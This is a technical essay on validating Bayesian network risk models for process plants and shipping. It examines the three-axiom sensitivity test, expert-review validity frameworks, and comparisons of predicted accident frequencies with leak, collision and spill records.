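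In this network, a turbine with a faulty control system is less likely to overspeed than one with a working system. Loughney and colleagues explain that faults make detection and shutdown more likely. Shutdown can limit the harm a fault does, but the result makes sense only if working turbines often overspeed for some other reason. Such a result is a reason to recheck the probability tables. Another row of results probably contains a misprint, because when overspeed becomes possible, one ignition probability rises 37-fold while the three others fall by 63%. Loughney and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the network satisfies the axioms, without going through them one by one. This conclusion is easier to reach because the wording of the first axiom does not make clear in which direction a probability should change.

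The maritime test by Fan and colleagues has a different weakness, because they selected the states to change according to their effect on the output. For each accident type, they took one factor, raised the probability of its most dangerous state by 10% and lowered that of its least dangerous state by the same amount, then did the same for five more factors. The probability of a collision rose step by step from 20.3% to 23.4%, and the other eight accident types also became more likely, each in its own run. Fan and colleagues took this as confirmation of the two axioms. However, moving probability from the state with the lowest collision risk to the state with the highest can only raise the probability of a collision, so at least the first step could not have failed.

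All three applications have an author from Liverpool John Moores University, where Jones wrote the thesis. Other groups use the axioms too, but their appearance in several papers does not show that several teams developed them independently.

### Dividing the explosion table by 100

Suppose a second engineer builds the leak network with the same graph and the same probabilities for leaks and ignition sources, but divides every entry in the explosion table by 100. The entries become 0.005, 0.0005, 0.0001 and 0.00001. The explosion probability falls from 0.0165 to 0.000165, or from one explosion in about 60 plant-years to one in about 6,000. At least one of the engineers must be badly wrong. The next table shows the results of applying the axioms to both networks.

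| Change | Explosion probability, original | Explosion probability, divided by 100 | Increase in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0165 | 0.000165 | – |
| Ignition source from 0.20 to 0.22 | 0.0176 | 0.000176 | 6% |
| Leak from 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.0179 | 0.000179 | 8% |
| Both changes | 0.0190 | 0.000190 | 15% |

Both networks pass the three-axiom test. Each cause raises the explosion probability, and the two together raise it more than either alone. The test and mutual information both rank leaks above ignition sources in each network. Given an explosion, the probability of a leak is 0.85 in the original network. In the second it is 0.00014 / 0.000165, which is also 0.85 because the factor of 100 cancels.

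This is not a peculiarity of the example. Take an accident with any number of independent causes, and a table in which adding a cause always raises the entry. Let p be the probability of one of the causes, A the accident probability when that cause is present, and B the accident probability when it is absent. The overall accident probability is

pA + (1 − p)B = B + p(A − B).

Because the causes are independent, the other causes have the same probabilities in both cases. A and B are therefore averages of table entries with the same weights. Every entry that goes into A is larger than the matching entry in B, so A is larger than B. Raising p therefore raises the accident probability, as the first axiom requires.

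For the third axiom, if the probability of a second cause is also raised, the same argument applies from the new starting point and the accident probability rises again. A set of increases therefore always has a larger effect than any smaller set within it. Neither argument depends on the size of the entries, so the network would still pass if an engineer divided them by a million.

The argument requires all the changes to go in the same direction. If the leak probability rises to 0.11 while the ignition probability falls to 0.18, the explosion probability increases by only 0.0002, compared with 0.0014 for the leak alone. The third axiom, taken literally, then fails even though nothing is wrong with the network. Analysts avoid this by changing every cause in the direction that makes the accident more likely, as Jones and Fan and colleagues did.

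The argument also requires the causes to be independent and to act directly on the accident. In the turbine network, a fault can damage the turbine but also triggers the shutdown, so the result could be in either direction. This makes the test more informative there and the unexpected direction more worth investigating.

Sensitivity analysis can make the second network look more trustworthy than the first. In the first, raising the leak probability from 0.1 to just over 0.125 takes the plant past the limit of 0.02. In the second, the explosion probability is only 0.0014 even if a leak is certain. An engineer using the second network might report that her conclusion is robust to any error in the leak probability and miss the problem in the explosion table.

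### Errors that the method finds

Testing the axioms does reveal some mistakes. Suppose a typist enters the explosion probability as 0.005 instead of 0.5 for years with both a leak and an ignition source. The explosion probability is then 0.041 if a leak is certain, but drops to 0.005 if an ignition source is certain too. This violates the third axiom, and anyone who ran the test would check the table and find the error. Reversed states are even easier to find. If someone enters the "leak" figures under "no leak", more leaks will mean fewer explosions. In a network with dozens of nodes, such mistakes are easy to make and hard to see by reading the tables.

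Other mistakes pass the axioms but show up in the rest of the analysis. With the swapped entries from the first section, which gave a leak alone 0.01 and an ignition source alone 0.05, the probability of an explosion still rises with each cause. But given an explosion, the probability of a leak is only 0.53, while the probability of an ignition source is 0.93. An engineer who believes that leaks are the main cause of explosions would notice that something is wrong, but this check works only if her belief is right.

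### Software

Ordinary network programs are enough for the simpler checks. Jones and Loughney and colleagues used Hugin, in which the analyst sets a node to a chosen state and reads the new probabilities at other nodes. Fan and colleagues used Netica. Fewer programs support more thorough analysis. Leonelli, Ramanathan and Wilkerson (2021), in *Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package*, suggest that Bayesian networks are rarely validated partly because few programs other than SamIam offer methods for it.

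Their free package, bnmonitor, draws sensitivity functions and can find the change in a table entry that would produce a desired output. An analyst would use it to get the last column of the table of limits for a larger network. The package also calculates the Chan–Darwiche distance between two versions of a network. For every complete set of states, it divides the probability in one version by the probability in the other, then subtracts the logarithm of the smallest ratio from that of the largest. The distance between the two leak networks is 5.3, compared with 3.2 for the typist's swap. This measure does reflect the factor of 100, but the engineers cannot use it to determine which version is right.

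Other functions in the package compare a network with data. They go through the records in order, forecast each one from those before it and flag variables whose forecasts are worse than chance would explain. In a demonstration with 392 medical records, the network forecast diabetes poorly in women with low blood glucose and a high body mass index. Varying the inputs would not have revealed this. Safety engineers with incident records could run the same check with little extra work once the network was in the software.

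### Whether "partial validation" is a fair description

Jones and Loughney and colleagues both call the three-axiom test "partial validation". According to the turbine paper, full validation would require closely monitoring the model's parameters over a period of time, which is impractical for a specific failure in a generator. The paper also states that its numerical results are "not significant in terms of being absolute" and only demonstrate that the method is practicable, so readers should not use the ignition probabilities in a safety case.

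Whether the phrase is fair depends on what validation means. Leonelli, Görgen and Smith describe it as checking that outputs are "in line with current understanding" and come from a defensible mechanism. The test is a reasonable part of validation by that definition, because it checks the network against knowledge about real plants, such as the expectation that leaks make explosions more likely. A network that contradicts that expectation has a fault.

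Under the stricter definition of validation, which requires the model to represent the real system well enough for its purpose, "partial validation" is misleading when the purpose is to show that a plant meets a numerical limit. "Consistency check" would be a better name, because "partial" suggests that the test reduces the uncertainty about the top-event probability. For networks like the leak example it does not, since a network whose output is 100 times too low passes just as easily.

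Yu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Realising advanced risk assessment of vessel traffic flows near offshore wind farms*, built a Bayesian network that could be partly validated. They used ship-tracking data for the nodes describing traffic near the turbines and, because there were too few accident records, asked experts for the probabilities of a collision. They propose comparing the traffic nodes with real tracking data. A good match would validate the traffic half of the network, but the collision half would still depend on expert judgement.

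## Expert review and validity checklists

When experts have supplied a network's probabilities, modellers commonly check the network by asking experts, often the same ones, whether it looks right. A favourable answer gives the network face validity.

Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013), in *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, were working with staff of the Australian customs and border service to model how long arriving passengers take to get through an airport. They had no complete dataset to test the network against. They thought it was necessary to ask the contributors whether they agreed with the model, but not sufficient, and wanted a more demanding check.

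Pitchforth and Mengersen borrowed from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. Psychologists cannot compare an intelligence test with intelligence itself, so they look for indirect signs, such as whether people with high scores also get good grades. Pitchforth and Mengersen similarly assume that a true model of the system exists but cannot be observed, and they look for signs that the network resembles it. The analogy is weaker for accidents, because an explosion is rare but easy to observe. Indirect checks on a safety network therefore substitute for records that somebody may be able to collect later.

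### Seven kinds of validity

The framework applies seven kinds of validity to four aspects of a network: structure (the choice of nodes and arrows), discretisation (the choice of states for each node), parameters (the entries in the probability tables) and behaviour (how the whole network responds to evidence). Modellers should test behaviour last because it depends on the other three.

| Kind of validity | Question for the reviewer | Example from the airport network |
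|---|---|---|
| Nomological | Does the network fit into the existing literature? | Research on terminals, way-finding and security |
| Face | Does it look as experts would expect? | Baggage delivery time affects the time passengers spend collecting bags |
| Content | Does it contain all the relevant factors and states, and no others? | Factors that the regulators consider important |
| Concurrent | Does part of it behave like the matching part of another network? | A customer satisfaction network for the same airport |
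| Convergent | Does it resemble models of similar systems? | Cargo passing through a seaport |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from models of different systems? | Students progressing through school |
| Predictive | Does it behave like the real system? | If no passengers arrive, it is certain that none are processed |

Looking at each aspect separately can reveal faults that a general impression would miss. Pitchforth and Mengersen give the example of a node with the states "above twelve people" and "below twelve people", which has no state for exactly twelve. In the leak example, the leak node has only the states yes and no. If the literature distinguishes small, medium and large leaks, the node has low content validity, because the network assigns the same probability of explosion to a dripping valve and a ruptured pipe.

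Unlike the three-axiom test, some of the seven questions could distinguish the two leak networks whose explosion tables differ by a factor of 100. Most questions about structure and discretisation would not help, because the networks have identical graphs and states. But a reviewer who compared the table entries with published figures, or with a network for another plant, would see that at least one of the two was far off.

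The value of such a comparison depends on where the other figures came from. If the second plant's engineers copied their explosion table from the first network, the two will agree whether or not the table is right. Networks that resemble existing models do better on nomological, concurrent and convergent validity, so repeating an error that has spread through the literature makes a network look more valid. However, Pitchforth and Mengersen allow a network to differ from the literature if its makers can justify the difference.

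They set no pass mark. They describe validity in terms of "additive strength", meaning that evidence accumulates over many tests and often no single test is conclusive. Pitchforth, Wu and Mengersen (2014), in *Applying a validation framework to a working airport terminal model*, later applied the framework to a network of the kind it was designed for. An airport is a fairly easy place to try it, since anyone can time a queue and compare the result with the prediction. Safety engineers have since applied the framework to models of very rare accidents, where predictions are harder to check.

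### Choosing the reviewers

Pitchforth and Mengersen call face validity the weakest of the seven kinds of validity. The main danger is criterion contamination, which means using the same material to build and test a model. Experts rarely disagree with their own judgement, so their approval of a network they helped to build is poor evidence that it is valid. The remedy is to split the experts at the start into one group that builds the network and another that only reviews it. If there are too few experts for that, the modeller can use different experts for different parts, or ask each expert to assess their own answers as a rival would.

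They also describe a test that makes it harder for reviewers to approve a network out of politeness. The modeller shows reviewers several versions of the network and asks them to identify the one the experts produced. With five versions, a reviewer who guesses has a 1 in 5 chance of being right, and three reviewers who guess independently have a 1 in 125 chance of all being right.

An engineer could give reviewers the leak network along with a copy in which the probabilities in the explosion table are divided by 100. If the reviewers could not tell which was the original, their approval of it would be no evidence that its explosion probability was roughly right. If they always picked the original, the engineer would learn only that they agreed with the builders, who could still be wrong.

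The number of reviewers matters less than their independence. Using invented figures again, suppose there is an even chance that the ignition probability of 0.2 is about right. An independent reviewer would approve it 90% of the time if it were right and 30% of the time if it were wrong. Each approval then triples the odds that the figure is right, so three approvals raise the probability to 27/28, or 96%.

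Now suppose all three reviewers look the figure up in the same handbook and therefore always agree. Their three approvals count as one, and the probability is only 3/4. If the builder also took the 0.2 from that handbook, the reviewers would approve it whether it was right or wrong, and the probability would stay at 1/2.

### An anchor and a cable

Tecklenburg and Sill Torres describe each step of such a review. Their network estimates the chance that a ship's anchor cuts the cable carrying an offshore wind farm's electricity to shore. They consulted a former ship's captain and a researcher in probabilistic modelling, each with six years' experience. In sessions of about an hour, one of the authors explained every node and asked questions such as whether the expert wanted to add anything and whether the probabilities seemed accurate.

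In the first version of the scenario, a ship has a mechanical failure and drifts in a traffic separation scheme (a system of one-way shipping lanes). The crew drops the anchor to stop the ship, and the anchor accidentally hits the cable. The captain considered the whole scenario unrealistic, so Tecklenburg and Sill Torres rewrote it so that human error leaves the anchor unsecured and it runs out uncontrolled. The researcher then suggested adding the weather, because other ships are less likely to notice the problem when visibility is poor.

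This is the paper's best evidence for expert review. Varying the probabilities would never have revealed that the scenario was unrealistic, and even accurate probabilities would have been useless for such a scenario.

The review was a much weaker check on the probabilities. Tecklenburg and Sill Torres describe changes to the scenario and the nodes, and the possibility of replacing a probability table with a function, but they do not mention either expert correcting a particular number. In the hour available, a reviewer spending ten seconds per row, with no time for explanations, could check 360 rows, while a single node with ten yes/no parents has 1,024. There were also only two sessions, so the captain commented on a version that was later replaced.

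Tecklenburg and Sill Torres next set individual nodes to their best and worst states. Two rows of the printed results appear to be swapped, because they show that the cable is certain to survive if the anchor hits it but has a 53% chance of being cut if the anchor misses. A later test has these results the right way round, so the mistake is probably in the printed table and not in the network.

Another result is harder to interpret. If a ship passes the cable's location, the probability of a cut is 52%, almost the same as when the anchor hits the cable. Nearly every ship that passes the cable in this network therefore appears to hit it. That is plausible if the node refers to a ship that is already dragging its anchor, but the node is named "Vessel passes cable location", and an expert who took the name literally would give a very different probability. Reviewers can easily find such ambiguities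 if they see the results as well as the graph.

### The NewNew Polar Bear test

The last test used a real event from October 2023, when the container ship *NewNew Polar Bear* dragged its anchor for about 100 nautical miles along the floor of the Baltic Sea and damaged a gas pipeline and two telecommunication cables. Tecklenburg and Sill Torres entered the circumstances into their network: night, a muddy seabed, no protection over the cable, more than one shackle (about 27 metres) of chain released, and an anchor that hits the cable. Before they did so, the network gave a 99% probability that the cable was intact. Afterwards, it gave a probability of about 55% that the cable was cut and 35% that it was damaged.

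They call this a significant change, but they had entered "anchor hits cable" as one of the facts. These accidents are rare because anchors seldom come loose and seldom hit a cable when they do, and the test started from the assumption that both had happened. Judging by the 99%, the network seems to put the probability of a hit at roughly 1%. If the modellers had made every probability of a hit in that node's table 100 times smaller, a hit would have a probability of about 1 in 10,000, and a cut cable would be 100 times less likely. The test would still have given 55%, because the factor of 100 cancels once the hit is known. The same thing happened when the engineer reasoned from an explosion back to a leak.

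The test does provide evidence on whether an anchor that hits an unprotected cable is likely to harm it, but that evidence is weak. If the cable was cut, a network that assigned a cut a probability of 90% would fit the event only 1.6 times as well as one that assigned 55%. The ship also damaged a pipeline and telecommunication cables, which are much thinner than a wind farm's export cable, so the event differed somewhat from the one in the model.

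Tecklenburg and Sill Torres left the season set to spring, although the incident happened in October. This probably made little difference, because the season would matter mainly through the weather, and the anchor had already hit the cable.

In a harder test, the modeller would leave out the hit, enter only the ship, the weather and the state of the anchor, and see how much the probability of a hit rose. She would also need to know how many ships in similar conditions did no damage, which she cannot learn from a report on one accident.

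### How "predictive validity" changed its meaning

In psychology, a test has predictive validity if its scores forecast something measured later, as when an entrance exam forecasts students' grades. Pitchforth and Mengersen start with a similar meaning and include the usual ways of fitting a model to data. But they wanted a framework for networks without data, so they also let the modeller compare the network with an "alternative hypothesised model", which experts might supply in a formal walkthrough or through case studies. Under this framework, a network can therefore have predictive validity if it agrees with what someone expects to happen.

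Tecklenburg and Sill Torres go further by counting the walkthrough itself as validation. They treat the captain's comments on drifting ships as evidence of predictive validity, although nobody had compared a prediction with any outcome or other benchmark.

Other papers use the label "predictive validity" for sensitivity analysis. *Probabilistic approach for characterising the static risk of ships using Bayesian networks* (Dinis, Teixeira and Guedes Soares, 2020) rates individual ships using data from the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, an agreement under which mostly European authorities inspect foreign ships in port. The network uses the parameters of the authorities' own scoring system, the Ship Risk Profile, as variables. The paper assesses predictive validity with a sensitivity analysis, which showed that the network was consistent with the profile's criteria and with other studies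 of inspection records.

That is a reasonable check that the network reproduces the scoring system, but it does not show whether the ships the network rates as risky later have more accidents.

Vojković and colleagues treat sensitivity analysis as verification, whereas another maritime paper treats the same kind of calculation as predictive validation.

A regulator who reads that a network has predictive validity therefore has to check what its output was compared with. If it was compared with an expert's expectation, the reported predictive validity is actually face validity.

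### Reviewing a network as a group

Even independent reviewers can defer to senior colleagues in a meeting or settle on the first answer they hear. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes software intended to prevent this. The software uses an adapted Delphi method, in which participants give their judgements anonymously, see what others said and then revise their own.

A BARD group works through six steps: exploring the problem, choosing variables, drawing arrows, filling in the probability tables, trying the network on scenarios and writing a report. Participants normally appear under pseudonyms and must make their own attempt at each step before seeing anyone else's. A facilitator then combines the attempts into a group version.

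Experts' private estimates help with validation because they show where the experts disagree. If one engineer puts the ignition probability at 0.05 and another at 0.5, a meeting might settle on 0.2, and the finished table would not show that they had disagreed. Nicholson and colleagues note that the common Bayesian network programs support validation against data but not the kind of structured expert validation that Pitchforth and Mengersen propose.

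In one of two experiments, 29 people used the BARD software alone, while 30 others received general training in reasoning and used ordinary office programs. Both groups wrote reports on three probability problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. Raters who did not know which tool each person had used gave the BARD users substantially higher marks.

In the other experiment, groups of up to eight analysts and a facilitator using BARD did better on all three problems than individuals using good pen-and-paper methods. Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison mixes the effect of the software with that of working in a group. Dropout was also lower in the BARD groups, where 145 of the 198 people (73%) took part in all five weeks, compared with 23 of the 44 individuals (52%).

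These experiments tested reasoning, which is only part of what a safety engineer needs, because she usually isn't given the figures to reason from. In one BARD training problem, about doping at the Olympics, participants receive the share of weightlifters who take drugs (4%) and the error rates of the test, and have to combine these figures correctly.

An earlier review by Rowe and Wright, which Nicholson and colleagues cite, found that Delphi groups generally did better than freely interacting groups at short-term forecasts and at estimating quantities. It is much less certain whether this advantage extends to estimating the probability of an accident that none of the participants has seen.

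### What reviewers have seen for themselves

The leak example shows which numbers an experienced reviewer can check. If the yearly probability of a leak is 0.1, an engineer who has spent 30 years at plants like this one should have seen about three. If someone had entered 0.001 instead, she would know from experience that it was too low.

The expert's own experience is weaker evidence about the probability of explosions. If the yearly probability were 0.0165, she would have a 61% chance of getting through 30 years without one. At 0.000165, the chance would be 99.5%. A 30-year career without an explosion therefore favours the lower figure by only 1.6 to 1. If she approves either number, she is relying mainly on other sources, such as a handbook or accident reports, which the model's builders may also have used.

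An expert may know that welders are often at work when leaks happen, and might point out within minutes that the network has no arrow between the two, which sensitivity analysis cannot reveal. A modeller with only an hour of the expert's time would therefore do better to ask what is missing and how often the common events happen than whether the probability of the top event seems right.

Defenders of structured review reply that it is the best check available when there are no data. Pitchforth and Mengersen argue that a modeller can still apply many tests without data, but they do not claim that passing them proves a network right. This is a good reason to review every network built from expert judgement, especially since most maritime modellers who validate at all rely on sensitivity analysis. But the best available evidence can still be too weak for some decisions, such as whether the probability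 of a cut is below a numerical limit.

Modellers also rarely lack data for a whole network. For example, ship-tracking records can show how often ships cross a cable, even if no anchor has ever cut it. For the numbers that only experts can supply, modellers could score the experts on similar questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well.

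## Comparison of predicted and recorded accident frequencies

Experts can judge whether a predicted accident frequency seems reasonable, but only accident records can show whether it is roughly right. To check it, analysts multiply the predicted yearly frequency by the number of years on record and see whether about that many accidents happened. This is easy in principle, but the records often contain very few accidents, and modellers may already have used them to set the network's probabilities. Both problems affect three marine networks built at Aalto University in Finland for ferry collisions, oil spills and groundings.

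### Ferry collisions in the Gulf of Finland

Montewka, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *A framework for risk assessment for maritime transportation systems*, modelled what happens when another ship strikes a passenger and car ferry in the open sea. The network follows the accident in stages:

- It compares the speed of impact with the speed at which a computer model of the ferry's inner hull breaks, which is between about 6.5 and 9 knots if the other ship has the same mass. The inner hull breaks in 61% of collisions.
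- If the impact is at least 20% faster than that and the angle is steep enough, the hole is large enough for dangerous flooding. This happens in 15% of collisions.
- Wave height and the ferry's stability then determine whether it capsizes, which happens in 1.8% of collisions.
- To estimate the number of deaths, the network compares the time the ferry takes to capsize with the time needed to evacuate it.

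Another input to the network is the yearly frequency of such collisions, for which Montewka and colleagues had two figures. A traffic simulator gave 0.07. They derived the other, 0.0075, from accident statistics, which recorded 0.2 collisions a year in the Gulf between ships of all types. They halved this rate because a ship in a collision may be either the striking or the struck one, took a tenth of the result as the ferries' share, and excluded three months of ice. The halving looks like a mistake, since every collision has a struck ship. Without it, the figure would be 0.015.

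The simulator's figure is about nine times the one from the accident statistics, which could have counted as a failed test of the simulator. Montewka and colleagues instead assumed that the true frequency lay between the two and treated every value in that range as equally likely. This is a reasonable way to express uncertainty, but it used the accident statistics to set the network's input, so they could no longer be used to test it. Over this range, the network implies that a collision capsizes a ferry in the Gulf once every 800 to 8,000 years, which is too rare to test against local records anyway.

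Montewka and colleagues compared their network's predictions with ferry accidents in north-west European waters between 1978 and 1994. On one graph, they plotted the predicted and recorded frequencies of accidents with at least a given number of deaths. The two curves were close for accidents with many deaths, which the researchers described as good agreement.

This agreement is weak evidence. The network gives frequencies for one gulf, while the record covers a much larger area, and Montewka and colleagues describe no adjustment for this. The record also includes groundings and fires, while the network covers only collisions, and none of the ferries that capsized in the record had collided with another ship. If the curves are on the same scale, adding the missing causes to the network would push its curve above the record, so the match may mean that the network overestimates collision risk.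 Montewka and colleagues mention the other causes as a possible reason why the curves diverge for smaller accidents, but do not consider that the same difference undermines the agreement for larger ones.

They also compared three intermediate results with other sources.

| Quantity | Network | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a struck ferry floods and capsizes | 0.018 | 0.0176, 0.0189 and 0.042 from three other models |
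| Probability of serious damage in a collision | 0.15 | 0.16 from a model based on accident statistics |
| Probability that at least 95% of those on board die, given flooding | 0.16 | 0.15 from accident records |

These figures are mostly close, but Montewka and colleagues did not say in advance how close they had to be. They accepted even 0.042, more than twice the network's 0.018, as the same order of magnitude. The last row is based on records of 31 accidents from 1987 to 2007, of which about five had such a high death rate. That is compatible with a true share anywhere between about 5% and 34%.

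The sources also overlap. Montewka and colleagues took the starting structure of their network from an event tree by Konovessis and Vassalos, who also co-wrote the sources of the historical curve, the 0.16 for serious damage and the two closest capsizing figures. The figures may still be correct, but they are not independent confirmations. Montewka and colleagues present the study as a demonstration of the method and do not claim to have found the "true numbers" for risk in the Gulf. The abstract reports good agreement with the available records, so someone who read only the abstract would probably get a different impression.

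### Oil spills and groundings

Goerlandt and Montewka (2015), in *A framework for risk analysis of maritime transportation systems*, used a Bayesian network to estimate how much oil would escape if another ship struck a tanker in the Gulf of Finland. The network gives a probability of about 0.006 a year for a spill of any size. The area had no reported accidental tanker spills between 1998 and 2014, and Goerlandt and Montewka called a comparison with this record "inconclusive".

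At the network's predicted rate of 0.006 spills a year, the probability of 17 years without a spill is 0.90. If the true rate were ten times higher, the probability would still be 0.36. The spill-free record is therefore only 2.5 times more likely under the network's prediction than under a rate ten times higher.

Collisions are more common than spills, but Goerlandt and Montewka had already used collision statistics to calculate the network's collision frequency. They started from 0.22 recorded collisions a year, added an allowance for unreported accidents and multiplied by the tankers' share of traffic. Comparing the result with the same statistics would only check that calculation.

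Goerlandt and Montewka compared their network with two earlier models for the Gulf, which gave higher probabilities of large spills. They concluded that their network was more accurate because the earlier models ignored local traffic and used simpler calculations of how much oil escapes. Those are good reasons to expect an improvement, but there have been no spills to test it against. This matters because they suggest that their results could be used to argue that the Gulf's capacity to clean up 30,000 tonnes of oil is sufficient, or even more than it needs. The network estimates that larger spills would occur about three times in a million years. They add that fires and sinkings, which the network leaves out, could cause larger spills.

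Groundings are common enough to test a predicted frequency against records. In *Towards an evidence-based probabilistic risk model for ship-grounding accidents*, Mazaheri, Montewka and Kujala (2016) used 115 accident reports and 90 incident reports to build a network with 32 contributing factors. The network gives a grounding probability of 0.0000162. They compared this with the results of two earlier networks, 0.0000104 and 0.0000337, but not with the number of recorded groundings.

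The two earlier networks were also among the sources for the probability tables, supplying at least some of the probabilities for 19 of the 33 nodes. The three results would therefore probably have been similar even if all of them were wrong.

Where the earlier literature did not cover a situation, Mazaheri and colleagues estimated its frequency as the share of the 205 reports in which it occurred. This probably overstates how common dangerous situations are, because every report describes an accident or a near miss. For example, poor training might be present in 10% of groundings but on only 2% of voyages. A comparison with real traffic could reveal such an error, but Mazaheri and colleagues do not state whether their grounding probability is per voyage or for some period of time. If it is per voyage, the network predicts about ten groundings in 600,000 voyages, and it would be wrong if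 coastguard records showed 50.

### The risk barometer and offshore leaks

The offshore risk barometer, which is not a Bayesian network, scores each safety barrier using measurements such as sensor tests, converts the scores into failure probabilities and enters these in a bow-tie diagram. It outputs a unitless level from 1 to 6 and does not predict the number of leaks. The reality check in *Validation of Dynamic Risk Analysis Supporting Integrated Operations Across Systems* therefore could not compare predicted and recorded frequencies, and confirmed only that corrosion and sand erosion are real hazards.

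The second method in that study, TEC2O, does predict a leak frequency, by multiplying a baseline frequency by factors for equipment condition and management quality. But to make the two methods comparable, the researchers dropped the baseline and kept only the multipliers, which can't be compared with a leak count. The operating history was also simulated, so there were no real leaks to count. The reality check did at least use accident records that had not helped to set the barometer's parameters, but an operator with many risers could run a better test by checking whether leaks are more common in months when the barometer is high.

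Few published Bayesian networks for process plants appear to have been compared with later leak or failure counts. The filter-bag network by Jones is a near exception, but that plant had recorded only one failure. The best-documented offshore comparison is for PLOFAM, a simpler model that estimates leak frequencies from the number of valves, flanges and other parts on an installation. Norwegian operators use these estimates in their risk analyses.

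Fossan and Sæbø (2018), in *Process leak for offshore installations frequency assessment model*, adjusted PLOFAM to give the same number of leaks as Norwegian installations had between 2006 and 2017. They then validated it on all the installations operating in those years and found that it reproduced the total, which was almost inevitable because they had adjusted it to match. Lloyd's Register (2018), their employer, describes the recorded leaks in a technical note that includes a chapter on setting the validation target from them. There were 260 incidents between 2001 and 2017, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Safety in numbers*.

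The fit also hides a decline in leak frequency. PLOFAM predicts about 30% more leaks than occurred in any year after 2011. Fossan and Sæbø chose this level partly to allow for problems that might appear as installations age. Comparing the prediction with the leaks recorded since 2017 would test that choice.

Still, leak records had already proved useful. The industry had relied for about a decade on an older model that predicted significantly more leaks. Experience with that model led the oil company Equinor to commission a replacement, a correction that was possible because leaks are frequent.

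### How much an accident-free record can show

Explosions and capsizings are much rarer than leaks, and long periods without one are weak evidence of how rare they are. In Rae and colleagues' example, the probability of forty accident-free years is 0.99996 if the yearly rate is one in a million and 0.961 if it is one in a thousand, a ratio of only 1.04. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would put the odds at 51 to 49 in favour of the lower rate after those forty years.

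If the yearly accident probability is p, the probability of n years without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n accident-free years, an analyst can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a rate of one in a thousand per year takes about 3,000 accident-free plant-years, and one in a million takes 3 million. For the tanker network, 17 years without a spill show only that the rate is probably below 0.18 a year, which is 30 times the prediction.

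The next table gives the number of plant-years after which an analyst could say with 95% confidence that the accident rate is below the limit. The number is higher if one accident occurs during that time.

| Limit on the yearly accident rate | No accidents | One accident | Two accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 150 | 237 | 315 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,300 |
| 0.000001 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

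The first row understates the difficulty for a plant that is only slightly below its limit. In the leak example, the explosion probability is 0.0165 and the limit is 0.02. Even if 0.0165 is correct, the chance of 150 plant-years without an explosion is only 8%. To have an even chance of showing that the rate is below 0.02, the engineer would need about 4,400 plant-years of data, with about 73 explosions expected in that time.

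### Pooling plants and fleets

Analysts obtain most accident frequencies by pooling records from many plants or ships. For example, 100 plants running for 30 years provide 3,000 plant-years of records, far more than any single plant could. Montewka and colleagues likewise pooled ferry accidents from much of Europe.

A pooled record gives an average, which may not apply to every plant. Suppose that 95 of the 100 plants have an accident rate of 0.0001 a year and five badly run ones have a rate of 0.01. There is about a one in six chance that none of the 100 has an accident in 30 years. The owners could then claim with 95% confidence that the average rate is below 0.001. This would be correct, since the average is 0.0006, but the rate at the five badly run plants would be ten times that limit. Fossan and Sæbø warn that the leak frequency of a single installation can differ significantly from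 the Norwegian average.

Pooling also assumes that the plants do not share a hidden weakness. If all 100 use a valve that starts to fail after 35 years, 30 accident-free years at each plant would not reveal the problem. Future conditions must also resemble past ones. Goerlandt and Montewka consider the old collision record not very informative because traffic, technology and safety programmes have since changed.

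Unreported accidents are another problem. Goerlandt and Montewka allowed for 20% of accidents going unreported, whereas Mazaheri and colleagues doubled the number of accident cases. If half of all accidents are missing, 3,000 plant-years without a reported accident support an upper limit no lower than 0.002 per plant-year. Underreporting is a serious concern for small leaks and minor groundings, but less so for explosions, which are hard to hide.

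Mazaheri and colleagues relied on expert judgement partly because they doubted that accidents are similar enough to be counted together, since each has its own ship, crew and circumstances. But this objection also applies to a Bayesian network, which gives the same probability to any two voyages with the same inputs. If voyages differ in ways that affect the risk of an accident, the network needs more variables. Using an expert's single figure for all of them does not avoid the problem.

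### Testing on leaks, near-collisions and alarms

As the leak example showed, engineers can still test a network on the more frequent events that come before an accident. *Analysis of HC leaks in 2010* (Vinnem and Røed, 2012) found an average of 14 hydrocarbon leaks a year on Norwegian offshore installations between 2008 and 2011. *Root causes of hydrocarbon leaks on offshore petroleum installations* reported 78 leaks for 2008 to 2014. If both papers used the same definition of a leak, there were about 56 in the first four years and 22 in the next three.

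A model fitted to the first four years would have predicted 42 leaks for the next three. If that prediction were correct, the probability of 22 or fewer leaks would be less than one in a thousand, so an engineer could have rejected it within three years. The same check on explosions might take centuries. Fitting and testing a model on the same years is risky because a model fitted to all seven years would have matched the total exactly.

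Near-collisions are harder to use because someone has to define them. Goerlandt and Montewka searched ship-tracking data for vessels that came within half a nautical mile of a tanker, then repeated the search at one nautical mile. Changing the limit changes which encounters are counted and often where they are. Alarm counts have a similar weakness, since they fall if operators raise the alarm threshold, even though the plant is no safer.

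A successful test on intermediate events also does not validate the last step to the accident. The frequency of explosions is the frequency of leaks multiplied by the probability that a leak leads to an explosion, and a leak count tests only the first factor. In the ferry study, the simulator used recorded ship movements but produced about nine times as many collisions as the accident statistics implied. Realistic traffic alone did not give the right collision rate, which also depends on how often crews fail to avoid each other.

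The second factor must be estimated from its own data, and the 3/n rule applies here too. To show that fewer than one leak in 1,000 explodes, an engineer would need about 3,000 leaks without an explosion. At 14 leaks a year, Norwegian operators would take more than 200 years to record that many. Even if none of the 260 recorded incidents had ignited, the upper bound on the probability of ignition would be about 1.2%. Fossan and Sæbø acknowledge that the ignition model designed for use with PLOFAM is quite uncertain because it relies on few ignited leaks.

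Because large leaks are much rarer than small ones, a model can match the total number of leaks while being wrong about the few that could destroy a platform. Fossan and Sæbø calculate that PLOFAM would remain valid even if two leaks of more than 100 kg/s, one of them above 300 kg/s, happened tomorrow. This is a fair statement of the uncertainty, but it also means that the record could hardly provide evidence against the model's predictions for the largest leaks.

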